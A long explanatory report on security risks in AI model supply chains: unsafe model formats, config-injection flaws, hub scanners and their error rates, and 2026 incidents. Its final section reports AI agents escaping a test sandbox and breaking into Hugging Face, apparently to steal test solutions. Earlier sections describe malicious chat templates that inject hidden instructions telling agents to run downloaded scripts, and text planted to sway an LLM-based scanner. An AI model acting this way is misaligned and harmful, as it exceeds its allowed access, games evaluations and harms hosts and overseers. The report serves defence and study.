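In Keras, safe_mode mainly protects against Lambda layers, which let a model's author wrap Python code as a layer. Skops instead lists any untrusted types in the file and loads it only if the user approves them. According to its documentation, skops cannot store a user's own functions.

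Scikit-learn's *Model persistence* rates ONNX as the most secure option for scikit-learn models, though ONNX doesn't support all of them. ONNX's safety comes mainly from limiting models to a small set of operations. TensorFlow's SavedModel format also describes a model as a graph of operations, but some of those operations can read files or contact other computers. TensorFlow's developers warn users not to assume that untrusted models in this format are safe.

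Formats that hold only weights move part of the risk to another file. If the retailer's team downloads safetensors weights and a Python script from the same stranger, the script can do anything a pickle could. XGBoost's own text format stores no executable code, but the XGBoost documentation recommends pickle for teams that need to preserve all their training settings.

### Six flaws in Keras and Skops

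Keras and Skops describe models in JSON, a text format for structured data that cannot run by itself, but the loader has to turn the text into Python objects. When the text gives a layer's type as "Dense", Keras finds the class with that name and calls it. If a loader accepts the name of some other function, a JSON file can be as dangerous as a pickle file.

Digregorio and colleagues reviewed the source code of both projects and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run an attacker's code. Before their work, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities listed only one flaw in Skops and none in the .keras format or safe_mode, probably more because few people had looked for flaws than because the protections were good.

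The first Keras flaw allowed a model file to specify an ordinary Python function where the loader expected a layer. Version 3.9 limited the loader to trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. The researchers then showed that an attack could work using only Keras's own functions, including one that turned safe_mode off, and the developers added stricter checks. The third flaw was easy to exploit because Keras accepted the setting safe_mode=True for files in the older HDF5 format but ignored it without a warning.

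Google's security team, which coordinates reports about Keras, declined to treat the HDF5 problem as fixable. It told the researchers that it no longer regarded safe_mode as a security boundary and that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code." The Keras developers, however, fixed the flaw in version 3.11.3 by applying the same restrictions to HDF5 files.

Two of the Skops flaws came from a mismatch between the types that Skops listed for approval and the functions it ran. A careful user could review the list, find nothing alarming and still run hostile code. Version 0.12.0 corrected both. The third flaw was in a tool that writes documentation for a model. If a model file was not in the Skops format, the tool loaded it as a pickle without telling the user. Since version 0.13.0, the tool has loaded pickles only with explicit permission.

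Digregorio and colleagues looked at Keras downloads after the release of version 3.9 and found that versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most newer ones. This suggests that many installations lack these fixes, although download counts don't show who loads untrusted files. The name safe_mode may also encourage misplaced trust, since the practitioners they surveyed felt much more comfortable with the option on.

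### Configuration files that name code

A model's configuration file lists settings such as the number of layers. If the model also needs custom Python code, the uploader puts it in the same repository. The trust_remote_code option in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for downloading and running models, controls whether the library may run such code. With the option set to False, the library should treat the configuration as settings and run only code the user has already installed.

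In June 2026, security researchers disclosed a flaw that defeated this protection. A configuration file could name another repository that the attacker controlled, and Transformers would download and run code from it without a warning. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had fixed the flaw three months earlier, in version 5.3.0. The fix keeps these configuration values away from the vulnerable code and requires consent before the library loads untrusted external kernels (small programs that speed up a model's calculations).

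Sources disagree about who was exposed. *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*, by Pluto Security, the company that found the flaw, limits exposure to versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x on machines that also have the kernels package. *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), a vulnerability record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto estimates that people downloaded the vulnerable versions 232 million times, but that number doesn't show how many machines had the kernels package or loaded a model from an untrusted source.

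Another flaw let a model's uploader override the user's decision not to trust remote code. GCVE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes how Transformers 5.2.0 handled LightGlue, a type of image-matching model. The library took the value of trust_remote_code from the model's own configuration file, even when the user had set it to False.

In January 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described similar flaws in three other libraries: NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, from Apple and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. All three passed configuration data to Hydra, a tool that builds whatever Python object a configuration names. The developers apparently expected only the names of the libraries' own classes, but Hydra accepts the name of any function and calls it with the arguments in the configuration.

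Uni2TS and FlexTok work only with safetensors files, which cannot store code. The vulnerability was in the libraries, which turned names supplied as text into function calls. Uni2TS took these names from a configuration file next to the weights, and FlexTok could also take them from the text metadata inside the safetensors file.

Palo Alto Networks notified the developers in April 2025. FlexTok's developers fixed their code in June, Salesforce fixed its code in July, and NVIDIA fixed NeMo in version 2.3.2. All three projects now check names against a list of permitted code. NeMo also checks the object that a name refers to, because a name that appears to belong to NeMo can refer to a dangerous function elsewhere.

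As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no attacks that used these flaws. Its parent company sells a product that detects them, so it has an interest in publicizing them, but the vendors' fixes confirm that the flaws were real. The NeMo flaw had apparently existed since at least 2020. In October 2025, Unit 42 counted more than 100 Python libraries that models on Hugging Face use, and almost 50 of those libraries used Hydra in some way. Hydra is dangerous only when a library gives it names from an untrusted file, so not necessarily all of them were vulnerable.

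A safer format therefore guarantees only that its loader, if it works correctly, won't run code stored in that file. The retailer's team would still have to find out which library reads the model's configuration, what that library does with it, and whether the model needs code from the uploader.

### Hugging Face's scanners

Of the five hubs that Digregorio and colleagues examined, only Hugging Face documented that it scans files before users download them. Kaggle Models relied mainly on the isolation of its online notebooks for protection, while TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub relied on their file formats. PyTorch Hub downloads a repository from GitHub and runs its Python code without any automated check.

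Hugging Face combined the results of four scanners: ClamAV, a general antivirus program; Picklescan, which checks pickles for suspicious imports; and commercial scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. With Hugging Face's permission, the researchers uploaded 11 test files several weeks after their flaws became public. Seven opened a command shell when loaded, and four were harmless.

Hugging Face labeled four of the seven harmful files "Unsafe" and two "Safe". The seventh never received a final label because JFrog's scan remained in a queue. Hugging Face labeled two of the four harmless files "Safe" and the other two "Unsafe".

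The two harmful files labeled "Safe" were in Skops, a format Hugging Face had introduced as a secure way to share models. None of the scanners supported it. Protect AI's scanner returned "No issue" and JFrog's returned "not a model", and Hugging Face's system labeled the files "Safe" based on these results.

The two harmless files labelled "Unsafe" were Keras models with Lambda layers that did nothing. Protect AI's scanner flagged them as suspicious because they contained Lambda layers, and JFrog's report described malicious code that wasn't there. The final label follows the most severe result from any scanner, so one false alarm can get a harmless file labelled "Unsafe". The same policy helps when a single scanner detects an attack that the others miss. Only Protect AI's scanner caught the file that exploited the first Keras flaw, after the company had added a rule for such attacks.

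The tests on these 11 files showed that Hugging Face could label a file "Safe" when no scanner was able to interpret it. Researchers chose the files to probe weak points, so the results don't measure how often the labels are wrong.

### Judging a function by how the model uses it

Most scanners look for the names of dangerous functions, so they can flag harmless models that use the same functions. Attackers can use getattr, a Python function that looks up part of an object by name, but many YOLO models, which detect objects in images, also use it when they rebuild their detection layers. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 popular pickle models that Hugging Face had labeled unsafe, most of them ordinary YOLO models, and found no malicious behavior in any of them.

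Their scanner, DITTO, tries to work out what a pickle would do with each function. It starts the framework's normal loading process but takes over when the pickle instructions begin. It runs routine instructions and records risky ones without running them, tracking how each result would affect later steps. DITTO then removes the routine steps and gives the rest to a language model, which decides whether the file is rebuilding a model or doing something else.

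Removing the routine steps cut the average record from about 255,000 tokens to 28,000. False alarms rose from 7 to 50 when the language model received the full record instead.

The table below compares tests by Qin and colleagues with those by Ali and Case (2026) in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*. The sets of models they tested overlap. ModelScan comes from Protect AI, and Fickling is an open-source pickle analyzer. ModelShield, Ali and Case's scanner, runs the model and monitors its behavior.

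| Scanner | Test | Harmful files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | Qin and colleagues: 92 harmful, 959 harmless | 0% | 0.7% |
| PickleScan | Qin and colleagues | 0% | 28.7% |
| ModelScan | Qin and colleagues | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| Fickling | Qin and colleagues | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| ModelShield | Ali and Case: 84 harmful, 252 harmless | 44.0% | 0% |
| PickleScan | Ali and Case | 6.0% | 6.3% |
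| ModelScan | Ali and Case | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| Fickling | Ali and Case | 97.6% | 100% |

The percentages from Qin and colleagues leave out files that a scanner couldn't process, which makes ModelScan look better because it failed on about a fifth of the files. The results also depend heavily on the choice of files and how the researchers ran each tool. PickleScan's false-alarm rate was more than four times as high in one test as in the other. Fickling missed almost all the malicious files in the test by Ali and Case, mainly because it couldn't read PyTorch's archive files. A scanner's accuracy in one test is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform on another team's downloads.

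Even DITTO's low false-alarm rate would create a lot of work on a large hub. Suppose a hub has 100,000 harmless pickle models and 40 harmful ones. At the rates in the table, DITTO would flag all 40 harmful models and about 700 harmless ones, so roughly one alarm in 19 would be real. PickleScan would flag about 28,700 harmless models.

DITTO's accuracy also depends on which language model it uses. The default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, missed no harmful files but raised 20 false alarms over three runs, and in 7 of them its verdict contradicted its own reasoning. GPT-4.1-nano missed 24 harmful files, mostly simple attack demonstrations that did no real damage. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite made no mistakes. An attacker could put text in a model file to persuade the language model to approve the file. DITTO caught a preliminary example of this, but that does not show it would withstand a determined attempt.

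### Watching a model run

ModelShield loads each model in a restricted process and gives it a made-up input, such as a random image. It records system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or contact another computer. It also tracks which of these requests the model caused, since the framework makes thousands of its own. It then compares the model's requests with 195 patterns of harmful behavior. For example, it raises an alarm if a model reads a private key and then sends the data elsewhere, but not if the model only reads the key.

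This caution explains why ModelShield flagged none of the 252 harmless files and missed 37 of the 84 harmful ones. Twenty-three of the missed files ran without doing anything that Ali and Case considered malicious, and 16 of these only printed a message. Four failed before they could do anything, and one contained no attack. The other nine needed Windows or software that wasn't installed, and ModelShield detected five of them after the researchers installed the missing packages.

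Whether a printed message counts as an attack depends on the purpose of the scan. The message is harmless, but it shows that the file can run its author's code, which a practitioner would probably want to know before loading the file.

In spring 2026, Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models from three hubs with ModelShield and confirmed 41 as malicious. PickleScan detected 56 percent of these and ModelScan 29 percent. The comparison favors ModelShield because it leaves out any harmful model that ModelShield missed. A fairer check used 10,000 of the models. The other scanners together raised 565 alarms on these, but manual inspection confirmed only eight malicious models, five of which ModelShield had found.

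A different approach is to define what a harmless model normally does and flag everything else. In their later paper, Digregorio and colleagues built a tool called RE-MOAT that does this. They ran 600 harmless models they had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, then listed the actions each framework needed to load a model or make predictions. Each list had only 4 to 21 entries, because models in the same framework behave much alike.

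RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks in its first test, including attacks on the Keras flaws described above, without a rule for any particular flaw. The researchers then used it to scan 77,974 models from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, which they inspected manually and confirmed were malicious. They didn't inspect the other 77,951, so this test can't show how many harmful models RE-MOAT missed.

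The large scan also checked only model loading. Of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found, 19 acted only when a program used the loaded model, so a scan that stopped after loading could have missed them.

RE-MOAT's result on a smaller set of 334 models again depended on the definition of an attack. The researchers labelled files as harmless if they only printed messages or failed to run, and RE-MOAT made no mistakes by those labels. It missed 21 of the 80 files that earlier work had labelled harmful.

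Running a model takes longer than reading its file. ModelShield needed a median of 12.3 seconds per model, compared with 0.07 seconds for PickleScan. One copy of ModelShield could check about 4,900 models a day, so it would need more than a year to check the roughly two million models on Hugging Face, though a hub could run many copies at once.

Attackers can also evade both kinds of scanner. Researchers have shown that an attacker can disguise a harmful file from scanners that only read it, although ModelShield detected all 29 disguised files that Ali and Case tried. Harmful code could evade scanners that run the file by activating only on a particular input or date, or only when it detects no monitoring. RE-MOAT has no defense against models that detect monitoring, though its developers knew of no malicious model that had done so.

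If a scanner that reads files gives the retailer's team a clean result, it recognized nothing harmful in the parts of the file it could interpret. A clean result from ModelShield or RE-MOAT means that the model did nothing those tools flag as harmful during one run, on one operating system, with certain packages and inputs. A backdoored model could pass all of these scanners, because it can give a wrong answer without any unusual file, function or network connection.

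## Measurements of public model hubs and AI projects

A team's chance of downloading a harmful model depends partly on how many are in circulation. Published counts of risky models range from five to more than 50,000, mainly because researchers count different things.

Some measurements count files that can run code, such as pickles and models that come with Python scripts. Most of these files are legitimate. Others count files with a known weakness, meaning one that a scanner or vulnerability database has recorded and an attacker could exploit. Few count malicious files, which are written to steal passwords or take over a computer.

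A weakness may also depend on the software that loads the file. JFrog describes a flaw in llama-cpp-python versions before 0.2.72 that let a template inside a model file run Python code when the library loaded it. An engineer with a newer version could receive an accurate warning about such a file and not be vulnerable to that flaw.

### Models that come with their own code

In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) examined the file lists of all public repositories on five hubs, where each repository holds one model's files. They counted a repository as having custom code if it had a custom-code tag or contained a Python file with a name that loading libraries look for, such as one beginning with "modeling_".

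| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 | 1.7% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 | 3.2% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 | 4.6% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% |

The researchers included every OpenMMLab repository because that hub has its own loading library. The counts leave out repositories whose only risky files are pickles, so more repositories can run code than the table shows.

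Developers usually have a good reason to include custom code, since a model with a new design needs instructions that the standard libraries don't yet contain. The number of new Hugging Face repositories with custom code peaked at 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen3.

Siddiq and colleagues first narrowed 128,487 Python files to the 67,009 that could run during loading. They then scanned these with three programs that look for insecure code and a fourth, YARA, that looks for patterns associated with malware. On Hugging Face, each program flagged between 4.6 and 7.7 percent of the repositories with custom code.

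Most of these warnings were not alarming. Bandit flagged the most repositories, but 78 percent of its warnings were about assert statements, which programmers commonly use to check their assumptions. More than 98 percent of the warnings from another program, CodeQL, were about code that might reveal a secret through the time it takes to compare two values. Of the YARA matches, 83 percent were for a file format used in 3D design, and Siddiq and colleagues do not treat the YARA matches as clear evidence of malware. Semgrep's warnings were more relevant, because many were about code that loads pickles unsafely, but a script with that weakness is not necessarily malicious.

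The study found tens of thousands of repositories able to run code and a few thousand with possible weaknesses, but it did not establish that any were malicious. It also can't show how many users let the code run. In 612 online discussions about the options that allow such code to run, the researchers found developers who thought trust_remote_code only permitted loading metadata.

### Flagged models in other people's software

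A vulnerable model matters more if many people build on it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* starts with 16,977 Hugging Face models listed in Protect AI's database in January 2026. The database covers code that runs when a model is loaded, unsafe operations that run when it is used, and backdoors built into its architecture. The researchers searched public code on GitHub for the models' exact names.

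They found 3,757 of the models (22.1 percent) in 5,040 software repositories, with 21,313 mentions in total. They also found 657 of them in 1,239 Spaces, applications hosted on Hugging Face that anyone can use through a browser.

These totals include uses that pose little risk. The model with the most mentions (976) is one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. To study how developers used the models, the researchers kept only Python files that were not tests, which reduced the 5,040 repositories to 817. Even in those files, a developer may mention a model in code that never runs.

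The researchers looked for recurring patterns of code around the model names in the remaining 1,156 files. None of the patterns included a check of the model's provenance (where it came from and what others had done to it) or a step to remove harmful content. Some developers passed a flagged model directly to a loading function with trust_remote_code=True. A company may check a model before adding its name to the code, which this method would miss. Most of these projects probably didn't do so.

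Fine-tuning can spread a weakness further. The researchers found 419 models that other people had fine-tuned from 136 of the flagged ones. Four of the flagged models accounted for 206 of these descendants. One of the four, the text-sentiment classifier distilbert-student, had more than 655,000 downloads and 24 descendants, only four of which had switched to safetensors.

However, the database relies on a scanner's results, which are sometimes wrong. YOLO11, the flagged model with the most descendants (100), belongs to a family of image models that scanners often flag because of ordinary code, as the laboratory tests showed.

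The estimated size of the problem also depends on what is counted. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 (1.3 percent) of them. But *Vulnerable Models* describes the database, as of April 2025, as four million scans of 1.4 million repositories. If both descriptions refer to the same scans, the 51,700 models make up 3.7 percent of the repositories. The number of issues is even less useful as a measure, because one model can have many.

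### Five malicious repositories out of 3.27 million

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes the largest recent search for malicious models. On November 26, 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones from two accounts. These had 2,428 downloads by the following day.

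All five contained GGUF files. GGUF is a format that packs a language model into one file so that people can run it on their own computers with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio or Ollama. Besides the weights, the file usually contains a chat template, a short program that runs before each reply and combines the user's messages, the model's earlier answers and any standing instructions into a single text for the model to read. The user sees only the messages and the answers.

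An attacker who controls the template can add instructions that the user never sees. Current programs run templates in a restricted environment, so a template can't start other software by itself. The attackers instead used the template to make the model output requests for a person or an AI agent to run something.

In the two models from an account called Mir2k, the template contained an instruction to begin every answer with the same line of PowerShell, the command language of Windows. If the user ran the line, it searched the disk for the model file, extracted a program hidden at the end of the file and started it. GGUF loaders read only the parts of a file that its header lists, so the hidden program didn't affect the model's answers. The safetensors loader rejects files with extra data at the end, but models in that format can also come with a malicious template.

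The hidden program gave the attacker remote control of the computer. It could steal passwords saved in browsers, record keystrokes and use the webcam, and it mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that the program marked its process as critical to the system, so stopping it would crash Windows.

The three models from the other account, timdedid, targeted AI agents that can run commands. If the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack worked only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run the command. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. The phrase acted like a backdoor trigger, but examining the weights would not have revealed it because the attacker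 put it in the template.

Mir2k uploaded its models on November 22 and 24 with harmless templates, then replaced the templates on November 26. Someone who checked only the template on November 25 would have found nothing wrong. Anyone who downloaded the model that day has the hidden program but not the instruction that prompts the user to start it. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), antivirus software and pickle scanners did not flag the live files.

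### Why five is a minimum

The scan checked chat templates for a particular kind of attack. ThreatRoundup reports that the scan read 572,184 templates without running them, and Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, puts the number of GGUF repositories at 226,310. All five malicious repositories used GGUF, so the result provides little evidence about hostile pickles or Python scripts. The scan could also have missed templates with instructions that the researcher's rules did not recognize.

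Other searches suggest that harmful models are more common. Ali and Case's scan with ModelShield confirmed about one malicious model in 3,500, compared with Malspark's one in 655,000. The samples and definitions of "malicious" differ, but the gap is so large that each method probably found attacks that the other could not.

A scan on one day also misses what attackers upload later or have already deleted. In TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, JFrog describes a campaign that was most active three days after the Malspark scan. It used at least 3,501 Spaces and 201 model repositories, some of them empty, to lead visitors to malware. The attackers seemed to expect their pages to last only a day or two. A search for malicious model files would not have found this campaign even while it was active, because the malware was on another site.

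The count also excludes copies on other sites. On November 29, Cornelißen found that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but Ollama's public library still offered a file identical to one of them. Its page showed 173 downloads.

### What a warning means when harmful models are rare

Suppose that a scanner wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless models. That would be much better than DITTO's 0.7 percent in the laboratory. On the 3,273,389 repositories in the Malspark scan, the scanner would still raise about 3,300 false alarms. If it also detected all five malicious repositories, the share of alarms that were real would be

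5 / (5 + 3,273) ≈ 0.15%,

or about one in 656. Raising the number of harmful models improves this share, but not enough to make an alarm convincing. At the rate that Ali and Case found, the hub would have about 930 harmful models. A scanner that caught them all would still be wrong in 78 percent of its alarms.

An earlier, smaller scan had a similar result. According to a project description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the project searched more than 116,000 GGUF models for dangerous chat templates. A search for suspicious text flagged about 70 models, but the only one the project identified as dangerous was a researcher's demonstration of the llama-cpp-python flaw.

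A warning therefore doesn't mean that the model is probably malicious, but an engineer should still check it, because cleaning up after a break-in takes far more work than a check. If the cleanup took 1,000 hours and the warning had a 0.15 percent chance of being real, ignoring it would lead to 1.5 hours of work on average, so a 15-minute check is worth doing.

The number of false alarms is mainly a problem for the hub. A team that downloads 200 models a year would get a false alarm from the same scanner about once every five years, so it could investigate every warning or choose a different model. PickleScan flagged 28.7 percent of harmless files in one laboratory test. At that rate, the team would get about 57 false alarms a year and might well stop reading them.

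The calculation also treats every repository as equally suspicious, but an engineer does not have to. A warning about a file from a new account with no history deserves more concern than the same warning about a file from the organization that trained the model. Mir2k was a new account that had also created 12 empty repositories named after models people expected companies to release.

A second scanner can help if it makes different mistakes. If its false-alarm rate were also 0.1 percent and its errors were independent of the first scanner's, it would wrongly flag only about three of the 3,273 harmless models. With the five malicious ones, that would leave about eight models, most of them harmful. But many scanners look for the same function names, so a harmless model that sets off one is likely to set off others.

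### Downloads and victims

The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. Loading one of the Mir2k models did not by itself infect a computer, because the user also had to run the command. Some of the 2,428 downloads happened before the template contained the command.

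Düzgün treats the number of downloads as an upper limit on the number of affected users. That is reasonable for people who download a model for themselves, but an engineer can download a file once and share it with a whole company. The count also kept rising after the report, and Faisal cites a check that put it at 2,807 a day later. Disabling a repository stops new downloads from it but does not remove the file from anyone's computer.

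Attackers may also inflate download counts to make a model look popular. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a malicious repository with more than 200,000 downloads in a day, a figure the company considered likely artificial. A high count is therefore poor evidence of either harm or safety.

Public scans leave out private repositories and the internal collections where companies keep their own models. These may be safer because fewer people can upload to them, or they may keep copies of harmful models long after public hubs remove them. Public scans can't show which is more common.

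### Problems that developers report

Developers' discussions give a partial view of what happens after a model is downloaded. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers as *Vulnerable Models*, collected about 2.2 million discussions and issue reports from Hugging Face and GitHub. It started with 687,653 Hugging Face models that had at least one download and one "like", then followed links from the models' pages to related GitHub projects.

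Searching for words such as "vulnerability" would have found only about 1 percent of these posts. The researchers therefore trained a classifier on posts they had labeled by hand, which raised the number of security discussions found to 312,868, or 14 percent. In a sample they read, 13.3 percent of the posts were not about security, so the true total may be about 40,000 lower.

They also defined security broadly, counting accidents that make a system unreliable as well as attacks. The most common problem was incompatible software or files, which appeared in 34.5 percent of the 753 posts they analyzed in detail and often just caused a crash. Problems with third-party packages appeared in 24 percent of posts, and weaknesses that could let an attacker run code or misuse a website in 22.6 percent. These weaknesses included 85 instances of unsafe loading of files such as pickles.

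The table below shows how many times the researchers recorded a problem or a solution in each area. One post could contain several, and a solution in one area sometimes fixed a problem in another.

| Area | Problems | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and services | 339 | 289 |
| Models | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

Developers had the most success with problems that resemble those of ordinary software. Securing packages and other dependencies was the most common solution, appearing in 23.6 percent of posts, followed by safer code and safer deployment settings. The main suggestions were prompt changes and content filters for models, and anonymization and guardrails for data. Developers can often replace a faulty package with a corrected version, but they usually have no corrected version of a model that leaks its training data.

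Data integrity problems appeared in only 3.7 percent of posts. Poisoning could still be common, because developers may not notice it. Official records would show even less, since only 320 of the 312,868 discussions cited an entry in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities.

### Model servers open to the internet

A team can also put a harmless model on an insecure server. Deployment and infrastructure problems appeared in 21.7 percent of the posts that Nguyen and colleagues analyzed, most often because default settings were insecure or a user had changed a setting without understanding it.

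ComfyUI, a program for running image-generation models, accepts connections from other computers if a user starts it with the option "--listen 0.0.0.0". This is convenient on a home or office network, but if no firewall blocks outside traffic, strangers can connect too. A developer warned on the project's GitHub page that users had unknowingly exposed more than 1,000 copies of the program to the internet this way, and that attackers could take them over completely.

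This figure comes from one developer's post about one program, so it is weak evidence of how common exposed model servers are. It also counts every server an attacker could reach, whether or not anyone had attacked it. But none of the hub scans could have detected any of these servers, because the weakness is in how someone runs the model. The retailer's team wants customers to reach its chat window, but to find out whether they can also reach the server behind it, the team would have to test from outside its own network.

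## Reported attacks on AI packages, models and hubs

Incident reports show where attackers actually got in, rather than the possible entry points that scans of hubs and servers identify. Public accounts of five incidents from 2026 are detailed enough to reconstruct the attacks, but most leave the amount of harm uncertain.

### The LiteLLM packages

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. Developers and their automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public site for Python packages. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which stole passwords and keys.

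The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities, which LiteLLM ran in its automated release process. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, a bot exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository in late February and stole an access token, which works like a password. On March 19, a group called TeamPCP used access left over from that theft to distribute a version of Trivy that stole credentials. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to an exact version, so its release process ran the altered scanner, which stole LiteLLM's token for publishing on PyPI. Akamai gives a similar account of how the attackers got into Trivy.

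LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers then uploaded the packages straight to PyPI. They did not change the source code on GitHub, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack. Version 1.82.7 had malicious code in the file that runs LiteLLM's server. Version 1.82.8 also had a .pth file, which Python can run every time it starts, so the malware could steal data even if nobody used LiteLLM after installing it. The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

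A victim only had to install LiteLLM without specifying a version, or install another package that depended on it. The retailer's team, for example, could have had its passwords stolen just by rebuilding its website that morning. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Daniel Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and that the version requirements of 88 percent of them did not exclude the malicious releases.

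Sources disagree about how long the malicious LiteLLM packages were available. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, and Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes. The longer duration would more than account for the extra downloads, but it is not clear which duration is right. PyPI's timeline puts the first report of the malware 79 minutes after the upload, by which time, according to LiteLLM's timeline, PyPI had already quarantined the packages. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their machines, a window that covers both timelines.

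As with models, neither download count measures the number of victims. PyPI also traces malicious releases of a second package, from the communications company Telnyx, to the same Trivy compromise that affected LiteLLM.

Pinning would have protected most users. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a bundle of the program and its dependencies, were safe because the image pins those dependencies. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of all LiteLLM installs fetched whatever version was newest. It based the estimate on a comparison of downloads during the attack, about 780 a minute, with the usual rate of about 1,700.

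PyPI recommends lock files, which record the hash of every package, and a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore releases less than, say, three days old. Either would have kept out packages that were online for a few hours. A cooldown only works if somebody else installs the release first and notices the problem, and it can delay urgent security fixes.

LiteLLM could have pinned Trivy too. PyPI also advises projects to replace long-lived publishing tokens with credentials that expire quickly, which LiteLLM and Telnyx have since done. An attacker who steals such a credential has to use it almost at once, which makes an attack harder, though malware running inside the release process might still manage it.

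### The fake Privacy Filter

On May 7, 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its description almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run start.bat on Windows or loader.py on other systems.

The loader first ran decoy code that printed fake training output. It then called a function whose name suggested that it verified a checksum. The function instead fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. Because the command was on another site, the attacker could change it without editing the repository.

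On Windows, the command downloaded another program that requested administrator rights, set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore the malware, and installed a password stealer. The stealer collected browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets, SSH keys and screenshots. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without showing an error, so people who ran the loader there were not infected.

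The repository became the top trending model on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, such as a first and last name followed by three digits. The attackers in the game-cheat campaign that JFrog found in November also faked popularity. TechRadar reports that their accounts gave one another about 340,000 stars on GitHub.

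HiddenLayer did not estimate the number of victims. The malware could do serious damage to anyone who ran it on Windows, so HiddenLayer advises them to wipe the machine and replace every password stored on it.

Safer model formats would not have helped, since the victims ran the attacker's script themselves. Checking the account name would have exposed the fake, because the real model belonged to OpenAI. Anyone who read loader.py would also have seen that it disabled a security check on web connections and passed text from the internet to PowerShell, neither of which a model needs to do. HiddenLayer found nearly identical loaders in six repositories that another account had uploaded two weeks earlier, with names that suggested versions of popular models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

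### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an attacker broke into Hugging Face itself without relying on a user's mistake. Hugging Face's servers automatically process uploaded datasets. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset made one of these servers run code. The attacker then stole cloud credentials and used them to move into several internal clusters (groups of connected servers) over a weekend.

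Hugging Face published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach* summarizes how the attacker got in. The attacker first obtained passwords and the server's source code through a feature of the HDF5 file format that lets a data file refer to other files on the same computer. The attacker then put a template containing code into the dataset's configuration. As with the flaws in Transformers and Hydra, the server ran the code instead of reading the configuration only as data.

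Hugging Face recognized early on that an AI agent had carried out the attack, but did not know whose. On July 21, OpenAI said its own models had done it, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills with some of their usual refusals reduced. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in a server that stored software packages, escaped the test environment and reached the internet. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident".

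*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the agent was trying to cheat on the test after inferring that the hub might store the solutions. The agent took about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. According to Elastic Security Labs, Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agent accessed was test solutions in five datasets. Hugging Face also found no evidence that anyone had altered public models, datasets or packages. The harm Hugging Face established was therefore unauthorized access to internal data and credentials, plus the work of rebuilding servers and replacing passwords.

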